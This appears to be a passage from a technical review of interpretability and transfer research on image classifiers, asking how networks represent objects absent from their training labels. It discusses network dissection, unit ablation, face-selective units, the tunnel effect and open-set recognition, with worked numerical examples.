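They first tested which objects the scene network relied on. In photographs where people had outlined every object, they removed one object at a time until the network misclassified the scene, each time choosing the object whose removal least reduced the correct scene's score. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, compared with 28% for the wall and 21% for the window. Paintings remained in 81% of the art galleries, and bookcases in 96% of the bookstores. This is evidence that the network uses these objects, but it doesn't show which units respond to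 them.

Zhou and colleagues estimated each unit's receptive field, the part of the picture that affects its activation. The network's design allows a unit in the last pooling layer to depend on a square 195 pixels wide, which is most of the picture. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in every copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels. A large change in activation meant that the patch had covered something the unit responded to. They mapped these changes for each image, centred the maps on the point of strongest response and averaged them. The resulting receptive fields were only about 72 pixels wide.

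They then cut the 60 images that activated each unit most down to these regions, and asked online workers to name what the regions had in common and mark the exceptions. A unit's precision was the share of the 60 that fitted the name. Workers named one unit in the last pooling layer "lamps", with a precision of 84%, and another unit "dinner table", with a precision of 60%. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%. Units in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple patterns, while units in later layers responded more often to objects and scenes.

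The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network was trained on object labels. Several units often responded to the same object. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp. But 115 of the 256 units in the last pooling layer didn't respond to any particular object.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why some objects had more units than others. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a collection of scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. Units therefore seem to develop mainly for objects that help predict the labels, so a common object that appears in every kind of room would be of little use.

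### Measuring the overlap

The 60 strongest responses can't show how many lamps a unit misses, and naming units by hand is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the process with a collection of images in which people had labelled over a thousand concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they find the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture, keep the region above this threshold and compare it with the region that a concept covers:

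IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and both areas are summed over all the images. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied this method to a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. They raised the share of positions above the threshold to 1% and used a segmentation network to outline the concepts. The scene labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane", yet unit 150 in the last convolutional layer had an IoU of 0.09 with airplanes.

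To see what such a number means, suppose the test images have a million positions in total and airplanes cover 20,000 of them. The unit is above its threshold at 1% of positions, or 10,000. If 2,500 of those are on airplanes, the two regions together cover 10,000 + 20,000 − 2,500 = 27,500 positions, and the IoU is 2,500 / 27,500, or 0.09. Other amounts of overlap would give:

| Positions in both regions | Share of the unit's region on airplanes | Share of the airplane area covered | IoU |
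|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (chance) | 2% | 1% | 0.007 |
| 1,154 | 12% | 6% | 0.04 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 13% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The scores look low partly because the threshold fixes the size of the unit's region, so even a unit that responded only to airplanes couldn't score above 0.5 here. But a unit can count as an airplane detector even when 88% of its strongest responses are to something else.

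*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. It adds that even the best units shown in the original study had an IoU of no more than 0.3, and that only a small fraction of units passed the cut-off in ResNet, the network with the most detectors. Bau and colleagues had noted that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The method is therefore reasonable for comparing networks or layers, but not for counting a network's detectors.

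The automatic names given to units also depend on the activation threshold. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a looser threshold matches units with general concepts such as colours, textures and large regions, while a stricter one misses some objects. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of the names that people had written, counting only units that people could interpret consistently.

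In VGG-16, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part. The units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. Detectors for whole objects therefore appear mostly near the end of the convolutional layers, as the animal and artifact groups did in ResNet152.

### Switching units off

Overlap can't show whether the network uses a unit. To test this, Bau and colleagues set the outputs of chosen units to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the VGG-16 could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. They balanced the test so that guessing would score 50%.

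The four units whose removal did the most damage to "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy on all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate images, so the result isn't just due to picking units that happened to matter in the test.

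This is strong evidence that the network uses those units, but weaker evidence that it uses snow. A unit named "snow" may also respond to clouds or white walls, and removing the unit removes those responses too. To link the units to snow, one could cover the snow in the photographs and check whether the same units account for the drop in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues removed objects and Bau and colleagues removed units, so each did half of this test, but on different networks.

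Other researchers had removed units and found that the most selective ones were not especially important to a network's overall accuracy, and might even be harmful. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that selectivity predicts fairly well how much a unit matters to specific classes. The ski resort figures show how both findings can be true. Removing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. With 365 equally common scenes, getting every photograph of one scene wrong can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.27 points, so an average over all classes barely reflects this kind of damage.

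In some networks, the final layer's weights directly rank the units by their importance to each class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) averages each map in the last convolutional layer and computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. The units with the largest weights for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces. A large weight has little effect if the unit is rarely active, so the ranking is a useful guide to what the network uses but does not replace testing the effect of removing units.

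### Whether "detector" is the right word

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that even the most selective units are too unreliable to be called object detectors. They recorded AlexNet's responses to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and another 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs.

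That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because there were about 580 other photographs for every monarch. Even if a unit responded to 90% of monarchs and only 1% of the other images, 87% of its responses would be false alarms.

The same calculation largely reconciles the findings of Gale and colleagues with those of Bau and colleagues. When Bau and colleagues tested the airplane unit on ImageNet photographs, a simple threshold separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else. If the unit was equally accurate on both and all classes were the same size, about 99% of the images above the threshold would show no airplane, even though the unit carries a lot of information about airplanes. Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology.

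Gale and colleagues also examined three units with the highest IoU for "bus", two of them from networks trained on scenes. On average, photographs of buses activated the units more than other photographs did, but none reached Zhou and colleagues' standard of 75% precision, and one had a precision of zero. These units are much less selective than their names suggest, which is a good reason to report hit rates and false alarms along with the IoU.

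### Faces

Faces are a harder case because they are so common in ImageNet but have no class of their own. Yosinski and colleagues reported in 2015 that a unit in the fifth convolutional layer of an ImageNet network responded to the faces of both people and animals. The workers in Zhou and colleagues' study also named a unit in their ImageNet network "human face". Such a unit may have developed because human faces help predict labels such as clothing, or it may detect the faces of dogs and other labelled animals and also happen to respond to people.

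Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, tested whether a network needs human faces in its training images to develop a face module. They used face-detection software and two human raters to remove every ImageNet photograph that showed a human or other primate face, including cartoons. They also dropped the classes that had lost too many photographs, then trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images in 736 classes. Human faces were therefore absent from this network's training images, rather than present but unlabelled.

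Xu and colleagues compared each unit's average response to faces with its responses to 204 kinds of object. In the last convolutional layer of the network trained without faces, two units still responded significantly more to faces than to any object. An ordinary AlexNet had four such units, and they were much more selective. On average, they responded 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best object, compared with 1.29 times in the other network. When the researchers repeated the training without faces five times, one or two weakly selective units appeared each time.

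They also trained new classifiers on the layer's output, to find out what could be decoded from it:

| | Trained without faces | Ordinary AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a face among 205 categories | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Face units respond more to upright than to inverted faces | No | Yes |

The network trained without faces was therefore somewhat worse at recognising that something was a face but slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its representations of faces, which were more spread out and overlapped more with those of objects. The difference may not be entirely due to faces, though, because the ordinary AlexNet came already trained on all 1,000 classes and nearly twice as many photographs. Removing the same number of photographs at random would have been a fairer comparison. The screening also targeted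 the faces of primates, so dogs and cats could remain, and their eyes and muzzles may have supplied many of the features.

Some preference for faces exists even before training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. They counted each position in each feature map as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, 250 of these responded significantly more to faces, whereas at most about 43 would pass their statistical test by chance. The preference also held for new sets of faces. Scrambling the faces weakened the response, so the units weren't just reacting to isolated parts such as eyes.

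Baek and colleagues found units in the random networks that respond to other objects as well as to faces, so a face-responsive unit does not prove that a network learned anything about faces from its training images. Xu and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it shows how much stronger the preference for faces is in a network trained on images that include faces.

Research on monkeys suggests that "face unit" may be the wrong description. Some neurons in the macaque brain, called face cells, respond more to faces than to objects. Vinken, Prince and colleagues recorded these neurons while monkeys looked at hundreds of objects (*The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, 2023). A neuron's responses to the objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and colour and simple shape couldn't explain this. On this view, a face cell responds to general features that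 many objects have to some degree and faces have to a high degree.

A follow-up by the same group, *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, studied objects in which people see a face. The face cells responded mainly to parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt or the round yolk of an egg, and the parts didn't need to be arranged like a face. If units in classifiers work the same way, it would not be surprising for a unit that responds to faces to appear without any faces in training. Researchers could test this by predicting each unit's response to faces from its responses to objects.

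*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, published in March 2026, limits this account. It reports that macaque face cells start with a code that works for objects in general but switch to a face-specific code about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* describes this as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart. An ordinary classifier such as AlexNet processes each picture in a single pass, so its units cannot switch codes later. Its face units are probably more like the macaque cells before the switch, when Vinken and colleagues' account fits best.

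### Directions instead of units

A single activation is one direction in a layer's representation, but a linear probe can use any direction. Bau and colleagues tested whether the directions of single units are special by applying a random rotation to the 256 activations at each position in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. The rotation replaces each activation with a mixture of all 256 and preserves the distances between representations. A linear probe can decode exactly as much after the rotation as before, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

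Single units therefore match nameable objects far better than random directions do, which is a good reason to study them. The experiment also shows that almost all detectors can disappear without loss of decodable information, so a layer with no unit for lamps may still represent lamps well. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* acknowledges that the method can't identify a group of units that represent a concept together.

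Net2Vec, a method that Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2018, looks for such groups. It gives each unit k a weight wₖ for the concept and adds up the weighted maps:

s(p) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p)

Here Aₖ(p) is the activation of unit k at position p. According to the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), the combination counts as a detector if it overlaps the concept enough, just as for a single unit. In the example with lamps, balloons and vases, weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 would pick out the lamps. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed several units and that many units contributed to more than one concept. But Net2Vec learns its weights from labelled outlines, so it is a kind of probe. Its scores show what can be decoded and need the same checks on new images and random-weight networks.

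A concept vector goes a step further and connects a direction to the network's answers. A researcher trains a linear classifier to separate photographs with lamps from photographs without them, and takes the direction v in which the classifier's "lamp" score rises fastest. The sensitivity of class k to lamps is then the rate at which its score zₖ changes as the representation h moves along v:

sensitivity = ∇zₖ(h) · v

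At the penultimate layer, the sensitivity is wₖ · v. For example, with two activations, a lamp vector of (0.6, 0.8) and "living room" weights of (2, 1) give a sensitivity of 2.0. If the "garage" weights are (−1, 0.5), the sensitivity is −0.2, so adding the lamp vector to the representation makes "living room" more likely and "garage" slightly less likely.

This is closer to evidence of use, but it has two weaknesses. First, if most photographs with lamps also contain sofas, v may be partly a sofa direction. Second, the sensitivity describes the effect of an artificial change to the representation, which may be unlike any change a real lamp causes. A closer equivalent to switching off a unit would be to remove the direction from the representations of real photographs, by replacing h with h − (h · v)v for a v of length 1, and check which classes lose accuracy.

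Both methods require the researcher to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder can find directions that nobody thought to look for. It approximates each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ

The dᵢ are the directions, b is a constant, and the strengths fᵢ can't be negative. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so that most of them are zero for any one image. The set usually contains many more directions than the layer has activations.

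Suppose a layer with two activations represents a face as (1, 0), a wheel as (−0.5, 0.87) and a lamp as (−0.5, −0.87). Neither activation corresponds to one object, but a sparse autoencoder with three directions could recover all three objects as long as few of them appear together. In a picture with all three, the representations add up to (0, 0), the same as for a picture with none.

The 2025 study of the ImageNet hierarchy in DINOv2 used sparse autoencoders. People or a language model still have to name the directions that sparse autoencoders find, using the images that activate them most, so the problems with precision and false alarms remain. Given Heap and colleagues' results for random language models, vision researchers who report a feature for an unlabelled object have good reason to run the same method on a network with random weights. They should also change the feature's strength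 to see whether the output changes.

### Objects that a child's parents never named

In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues looked for untrained concepts in CVCL, a model of how a child learns words. Other researchers had trained CVCL on about 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The training set paired 600,285 video frames with 37,500 things adults said to the child.

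CVCL matches frames with sentences, unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels. One network represents a frame and another a sentence, and training makes the two representations similar if the sentence accompanied the frame and dissimilar if it didn't. A sentence may mention several objects or none that are in view. Here an object is unlabelled if its name, such as "rug", never occurs in the adults' speech.

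Ke and colleagues named the units in the image network with CLIP, a model that scores how well any word fits a picture. They recorded each unit's responses to a set of pictures and gave it the word, out of 30,427, whose scores on those pictures were most similar to the unit's responses. To check the name "rug", for example, they took the unit that best matched it, showed the network one picture of a rug and three of other objects, and counted the answer as correct if the rug activated the unit most. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

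| Image network | Objects named in the speech | Objects not named |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL, matching pictures to words | 36.2% | – |
| CVCL, single units | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Same child's video, no speech | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| ResNeXt50 trained on ImageNet | 88.2% | 93.3% |

CVCL's units detected objects that the adults never named almost as well as objects they did name. The network trained on the video alone did equally well, so the speech seems to have contributed little to these units. The first row also shows that a unit can detect an object well even when the model matches that object poorly with its name.

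These accuracies cover only the objects for which the method found a unit, slightly under half of the 200 kinds in the test. The same network with random weights had units for about 28% of the kinds, so many of the matches need no training. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the names are spurious. They also named and tested the units on the same collection of object pictures, and because they chose the best-matching unit for each object, this could raise the scores.

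People learn the names of the objects outside the vocabulary later, at an average age of 6.8 years compared with 5.0 for objects in the vocabulary. Ke and colleagues see this as a sign that visual concepts form before their names. But adults talking to a toddler mostly use simple words, so the missing words would tend to be ones people learn later, whatever the network had learned.

Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from examining the training video, so they couldn't check whether a given object appeared without being named or never appeared at all. If the child's home had no rug, the "rug" class would be absent from the training video, and the "rug" unit's success would depend on features learned from other things in the house.

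## Tests on classes absent from training

To test whether a classifier trained without elephants still represents them differently from giraffes, researchers cluster its representations of both animals or train a linear probe on them. Most of these tests come from research on transfer learning, in which people take a network trained on ImageNet and use it for another purpose.

### Classes at a growing distance from the labels

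Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, built a benchmark for networks trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, using new classes from the rest of the full ImageNet collection. They excluded every class above a training class in WordNet, such as "cat", which is above the training class "tiger cat". They also excluded people, classes with fewer than 782 photographs, any class that contained another candidate, and a few potentially offensive classes. This left 5,146 classes.

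To rank these classes by their distance from the training classes, they used a measure called Lin similarity,

similarity = 2 · IC(a) / (IC(c₁) + IC(c₂))

where a is the nearest shared ancestor of classes c₁ and c₂. IC(c) is −log p(c), and p(c) is the share of all classes that lie at or below c in the tree. In a tree of 10,000 classes, two kinds of cat whose nearest shared ancestor covers 10 classes have a similarity of 0.75. If the nearest shared ancestor covers 2,500 classes, the similarity is only 0.15. Unlike a measure based on depth, this one doesn't assume that classes at the same level of WordNet are equally specific.

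Each new class was scored by its similarity to the closest training class, and the ranked list gave five levels of 1,000 classes. For each level, Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the penultimate layer, using between 732 and 1,300 photographs per class, and tested it on 50 others. They compared 31 networks, including these four:

| Probe accuracy | Training classes | Level 1 (nearest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (farthest) |
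|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 67.9% | 63.1% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained without labels (DINO) | 74.8% | 71.1% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| VGG-19 | 74.1% | 66.1% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 79.6% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 51.5% |

Even at the greatest distance, the label-trained ResNet-50 separates unfamiliar objects well enough for a probe to name 52% of the photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% by guessing. The benchmark has no random-weight baseline, but the randomly weighted AlexNet mentioned earlier reached only 12% on ImageNet's standard classes, so training probably accounts for most of the 52%.

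The distant classes may be harder to tell apart, but that can't fully explain the fall from 75.8% to 52.0%. When Sariyildiz and colleagues retrained the whole ResNet-50 on each level, the probe on frozen features fell further behind the retrained network as the distance grew.

But the labels, too, can explain only part of the fall in accuracy. The DINO network learned from the same photographs without labels, and its accuracy still fell by 17 points, compared with 24 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The labels may therefore account for about 7 points of the fall. This estimate is rough because the two networks' training also differed in other ways.

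The labels had a much larger effect when the probe had few examples to learn from. With one photograph per class, the label-trained ResNet-50 reached 45.0% on its training classes, 25.9% on level 1 and 12.2% on level 5. The DINO network reached 23.6%, 19.8% and 12.6%. Training on labels separates the labelled classes so clearly that a probe can often recognize a class from a single example. New classes are not separated as clearly, but a probe with hundreds of examples can still recognize many of their photographs.

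Some ways of improving accuracy on the training classes made the features worse for new ones. CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another and mixes their labels to match, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the training classes from 75.8% to 78.3% but lowered it on level 4 from 58.1% to 52.9%. DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 had almost disappeared by level 3.

Some of these classes may be unlabelled rather than absent, because the selection rules concern only the labels.

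### Clustering new datasets

Nguyen and Kornblith tried to find new classes without giving the network or the clustering method any examples of them. They took the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 networks trained on BREEDS or on all of ImageNet, and clustered four outside datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Overlap with ImageNet's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 5 | Daisy |
| Aerial images of land use | 21 | Possibly buildings |
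| Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 25 of the breeds |
| Cars by make, model and year | 196 | Only general types, such as "sports car" |

The clusters largely matched the true classes for every dataset except the cars. Nguyen and Kornblith then compared networks trained on the BREEDS subclasses with networks trained only on the superclasses. Fine labels raised purity substantially for the pets, but only slightly for the other datasets. The pets are the only dataset with a large overlap with the training classes, so fine labels seem to have helped mainly by teaching the network breeds that appeared in the test.

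Nguyen and Kornblith slightly overstate the role of superclass labels when they conclude that most of the signal for clustering new data comes from them. BYOL, a network trained without labels, also clustered the new datasets well. With the same ImageNet photographs, training on labels gave better results for the pets and cars, but labels weren't necessary for the flowers and land-use images. A forest and a beach differ in colour from the air, so even a network with random weights might separate them fairly well.

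### Losses that separate the training classes too well

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. They measured how far each loss separated the training classes at the penultimate layer:

separation = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

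Distance here is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations. If photographs of the same class are 0.3 apart on average and all photographs are 0.5 apart, the separation is 0.4. Full neural collapse would give 1. The researchers then trained linear probes on eight other datasets. Five of the losses show the pattern:

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars | Food | Pets |
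|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 74.6% | 92.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% | 73.4% | 92.5% |
| Softmax with dropout | 77.5% | 0.46 | 54.7% | 72.6% | 92.6% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 62.0% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 39.8% | 84.7% |

Losses that separated the ImageNet classes more tended to produce worse features for the other datasets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93.

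Performance dropped most on the car dataset, perhaps because ImageNet contains many cars but doesn't label their makes and models. Many of the dataset's 196 classes are therefore closer to subclasses merged under a broader label than to classes absent from training. A loss that pulls all sports cars together removes the differences a probe needs to tell car models apart.

Pets were again the exception. The probes did slightly better there when classes were slightly more separated than ordinary softmax makes them. Kornblith and colleagues attribute this to the 25 breeds shared with ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier reaches 71.2% accuracy on pets without any new training when its predictions are mapped to the pet labels.

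Kornblith and colleagues also discarded the networks' final layers and relearned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 photographs. The ordering reversed, and the softmax features performed worst. They describe the high-separation features as overfit to the training classes rather than to the training photographs.

Cosine softmax provides a cleaner test, because changing its temperature changes the separation while everything else stays the same. Each score is the cosine between the representation and the class's weights, divided by the temperature. At a higher temperature, the same cosines give less confident probabilities, so the network has to separate the classes further to reach the same loss. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but increased separation from 0.56 to 0.77 and reduced probe accuracy on the cars from 45.1% to 25.7%. Networks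 with equal accuracy on their own task can therefore differ greatly in what they represent about new objects.

Ranking training methods by clustering doesn't always give the same order. Sigmoid cross-entropy and dropout gave better clusters on new datasets than softmax did, perhaps because some compression makes groups more prominent. Squared error was worse on both measures.

The damage is limited to the network's later layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of networks trained with different losses and found consistent differences only in the last third. When they retrained the whole network on each new dataset, the best loss beat softmax by an average of 0.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

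### The tunnel effect

If the final layers fit the training classes too closely, an earlier layer may work better for recognizing new ones. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues tested this in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) by attaching a probe to every layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In VGG-19, probes for the ten training classes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7.

The remaining layers added little accuracy but compressed the representations. The researchers call these layers the tunnel and the earlier ones the extractor. To measure the compression, they counted the directions in which the variance of a layer's representations exceeded a thousandth of the variance in the strongest direction. In the later layers of VGG-19, the count fell to about ten, the number of classes.

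They then trained probes on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had not been trained on. Accuracy on these classes dropped through the tunnel, roughly as the number of directions did. In most experiments, the best layer for new classes was the last one before the tunnel.

A probe for the training classes can't reveal this loss, because its accuracy stays nearly flat through the same layers. The tunnel keeps the differences between the ten labels and removes other differences. A researcher who looked for elephants only at the penultimate layer could conclude that the network had never separated them from giraffes, when an earlier layer had done so quite well.

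The tunnel forms very early in training. In VGG-19, the number of directions in the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 steps. The weights in those layers changed much less than those in the extractor, but resetting them to their starting values greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

Adding layers to a simple network only made the tunnel longer, because the extractor always ended at about the same layer. Training on more classes made the tunnel shorter. In ResNet-34, it began at layer 19 with three CIFAR-10 classes and at layer 31 with all 100 CIFAR-100 classes. Adding more images of the same ten classes did not shorten the tunnel in VGG-19.

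### Why ImageNet networks lose less

The tunnel might be much less of a problem in ordinary use, since CIFAR images are tiny and the label sets are small. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) addresses this objection, arguing that the strength of the effect depends on the number of classes, the image resolution and data augmentation. It treats collapse in the intermediate layers as the likely cause of the tunnel.

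Later measurements support at least part of this. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, calculated how much probe accuracy on new data drops between the best layer and the last one, relative to the best. They compared ordinary training with training that starts from unusually small class scores:

| Network and training set | Loss at the last layer, ordinary training | Loss with small starting scores |
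|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 54% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 19% | 50% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-34, 100 ImageNet classes | 6% | 52% |
| ResNet-34, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 5% | 23% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 5% | 22% |

In ordinary training, the kind of photograph seems to matter more than the number of classes. With 100 classes, ResNet-34 lost 16% on CIFAR and 6% on ImageNet. Going from 100 to 1,000 ImageNet classes reduced the loss by only one percentage point. The number of classes made a clearer difference on CIFAR, where ResNet-18 lost 29% with ten classes and 19% with 100.

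A loss of 5% also suggests that the benchmark by Sariyildiz and colleagues, which used only the penultimate layer, doesn't underestimate ResNet-50 by much. The penultimate layer may be a worse choice for a network like VGG-19.

The last column of the table shows that a large ImageNet network can still lose a lot. A high softmax temperature has the same effect as small starting scores, because softmax divides each score z by the temperature T. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at a temperature of 10. The network therefore has to make its scores much larger to become confident.

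Masarczyk and colleagues found that it does this by aligning the strongest directions of successive layers, so that each layer amplifies what the previous one amplified. If ten layers each stretch one direction by a factor of 1.5 and another by 1.1, the first grows 58-fold and the second 2.6-fold. A few directions come to dominate the representation. Because the gradients depend on the representation, they then have little variety with which to restore the other directions.

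This compression goes beyond neural collapse. With 1,000 classes, full collapse would leave class scores that vary along 999 directions. The scores of an ordinary ResNet-50 varied along 947, and those of one that started with small scores varied along 128. Researchers can therefore use temperature to control the compression, either to shrink a network or to keep more information about new objects.

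Compression may not always be harmful. Zhao and colleagues cite 2021 work by Galanti and others in which neural collapse improved transfer. The results on pets suggest that compression could help with new classes that closely resemble the training classes and hurt with the rest, which would reconcile this work with the other findings. Researchers could test this by training networks to different degrees of collapse and evaluating each one at all five of Sariyildiz and colleagues' levels.

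### Missing features or new ones

Open-set recognition is the task of detecting objects that belong to none of a classifier's trained classes. Methods for this often work quite well. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that these methods succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features. On this account, a network trained on dogs and trucks can flag an elephant because the image contains too few dog or truck features, without needing to detect anything new, such as a trunk.

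*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports results that fit this hypothesis. A classifier trained on handwritten digits found it harder to recognise characters from other alphabets as unknown than images of noise, presumably because the characters share strokes with digits. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 detected unknown photographs more easily when they were cropped than when they were shrunk to fit, because, according to the paper, cropping breaks up the familiar overall shapes. This is fairly weak evidence, because noise differs from digits in so many ways that almost any method should detect it.

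*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar training class. A network that detected new features directly could avoid this mistake whenever the new class had a distinctive feature. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) finds that anomaly detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network doesn't capture. The paper reduces these misses by also measuring what the network's features leave unexplained.

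Classes farther from the training classes are therefore easier to recognise as unknown but harder to tell apart from one another with a probe. Both effects make sense if a network represents every image using features it learned for its training labels.

Still, the hypothesis can't fully explain what the layers contain. If a network encoded only the absence of familiar features, it would represent all unfamiliar objects in much the same way, and a probe couldn't correctly classify 52% of photographs from 1,000 distant classes. The network trained without faces is another counterexample, because it could still tell people apart.

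A classifier's penultimate layer can contain information that distinguishes two untrained classes even when its label scores don't. Suppose the layer has four activations, and the final layer gives "dog" the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and "truck" the weights (0, 1, 0, 0). An elephant has the representation (0.1, 0.1, 1, 0) and a giraffe has (0.1, 0.1, 0, 1). Both get a score of 0.1 for each label, whereas an ordinary dog would get 1 for "dog". A detector that uses the scores flags both animals as unknown and can't distinguish them. A probe on the penultimate layer with the weights (0, 0, 1, −1) separates them, giving 1 for the elephant and −1 for the giraffe.

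Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that something like this happens in real classifiers. Their "attenuation hypothesis" is that small weights in the final layer suppress features that would help tell known classes from unknown ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after multiplication by these weights. It outperformed earlier methods across several architectures, and removing either set of features made it worse. The score-based methods that Dietterich and Guyer set out to explain may therefore depend on the absence of familiar features because they use the output, after the final layer has discarded much of the other feature information.

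Compression should make missing features easier to notice because it confines each training class to a small, well-defined region. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that collapse improves detection of unknown objects. A network can therefore become better at detecting that an elephant is unfamiliar while losing the information that distinguishes it from a giraffe.

### Classes that a network has forgotten

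In continual learning, a network learns one group of classes after another, and it usually becomes much worse at naming the earlier classes, which are missing from its later training images. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) separates two kinds of forgetting. Shallow forgetting is the drop in the network's own accuracy on the old classes, and deep forgetting is the drop in the accuracy of a linear probe trained on its last-layer representations.

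Researchers trained ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-100, small ImageNet pictures and photographs of birds, replaying some of the old images during later training. A small store of old images prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took a much larger one. The gap between the two kinds of forgetting closed completely only when the network replayed nearly all of the old data. Networks pretrained on other images showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay.

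The researchers attribute the gap to the small number of stored images. Many boundaries separate a handful of beagles from a handful of poodles, and the final layer can learn one that misclassifies most other photographs of the two breeds. The representations remain separable, so a probe trained on more examples can find a better boundary.

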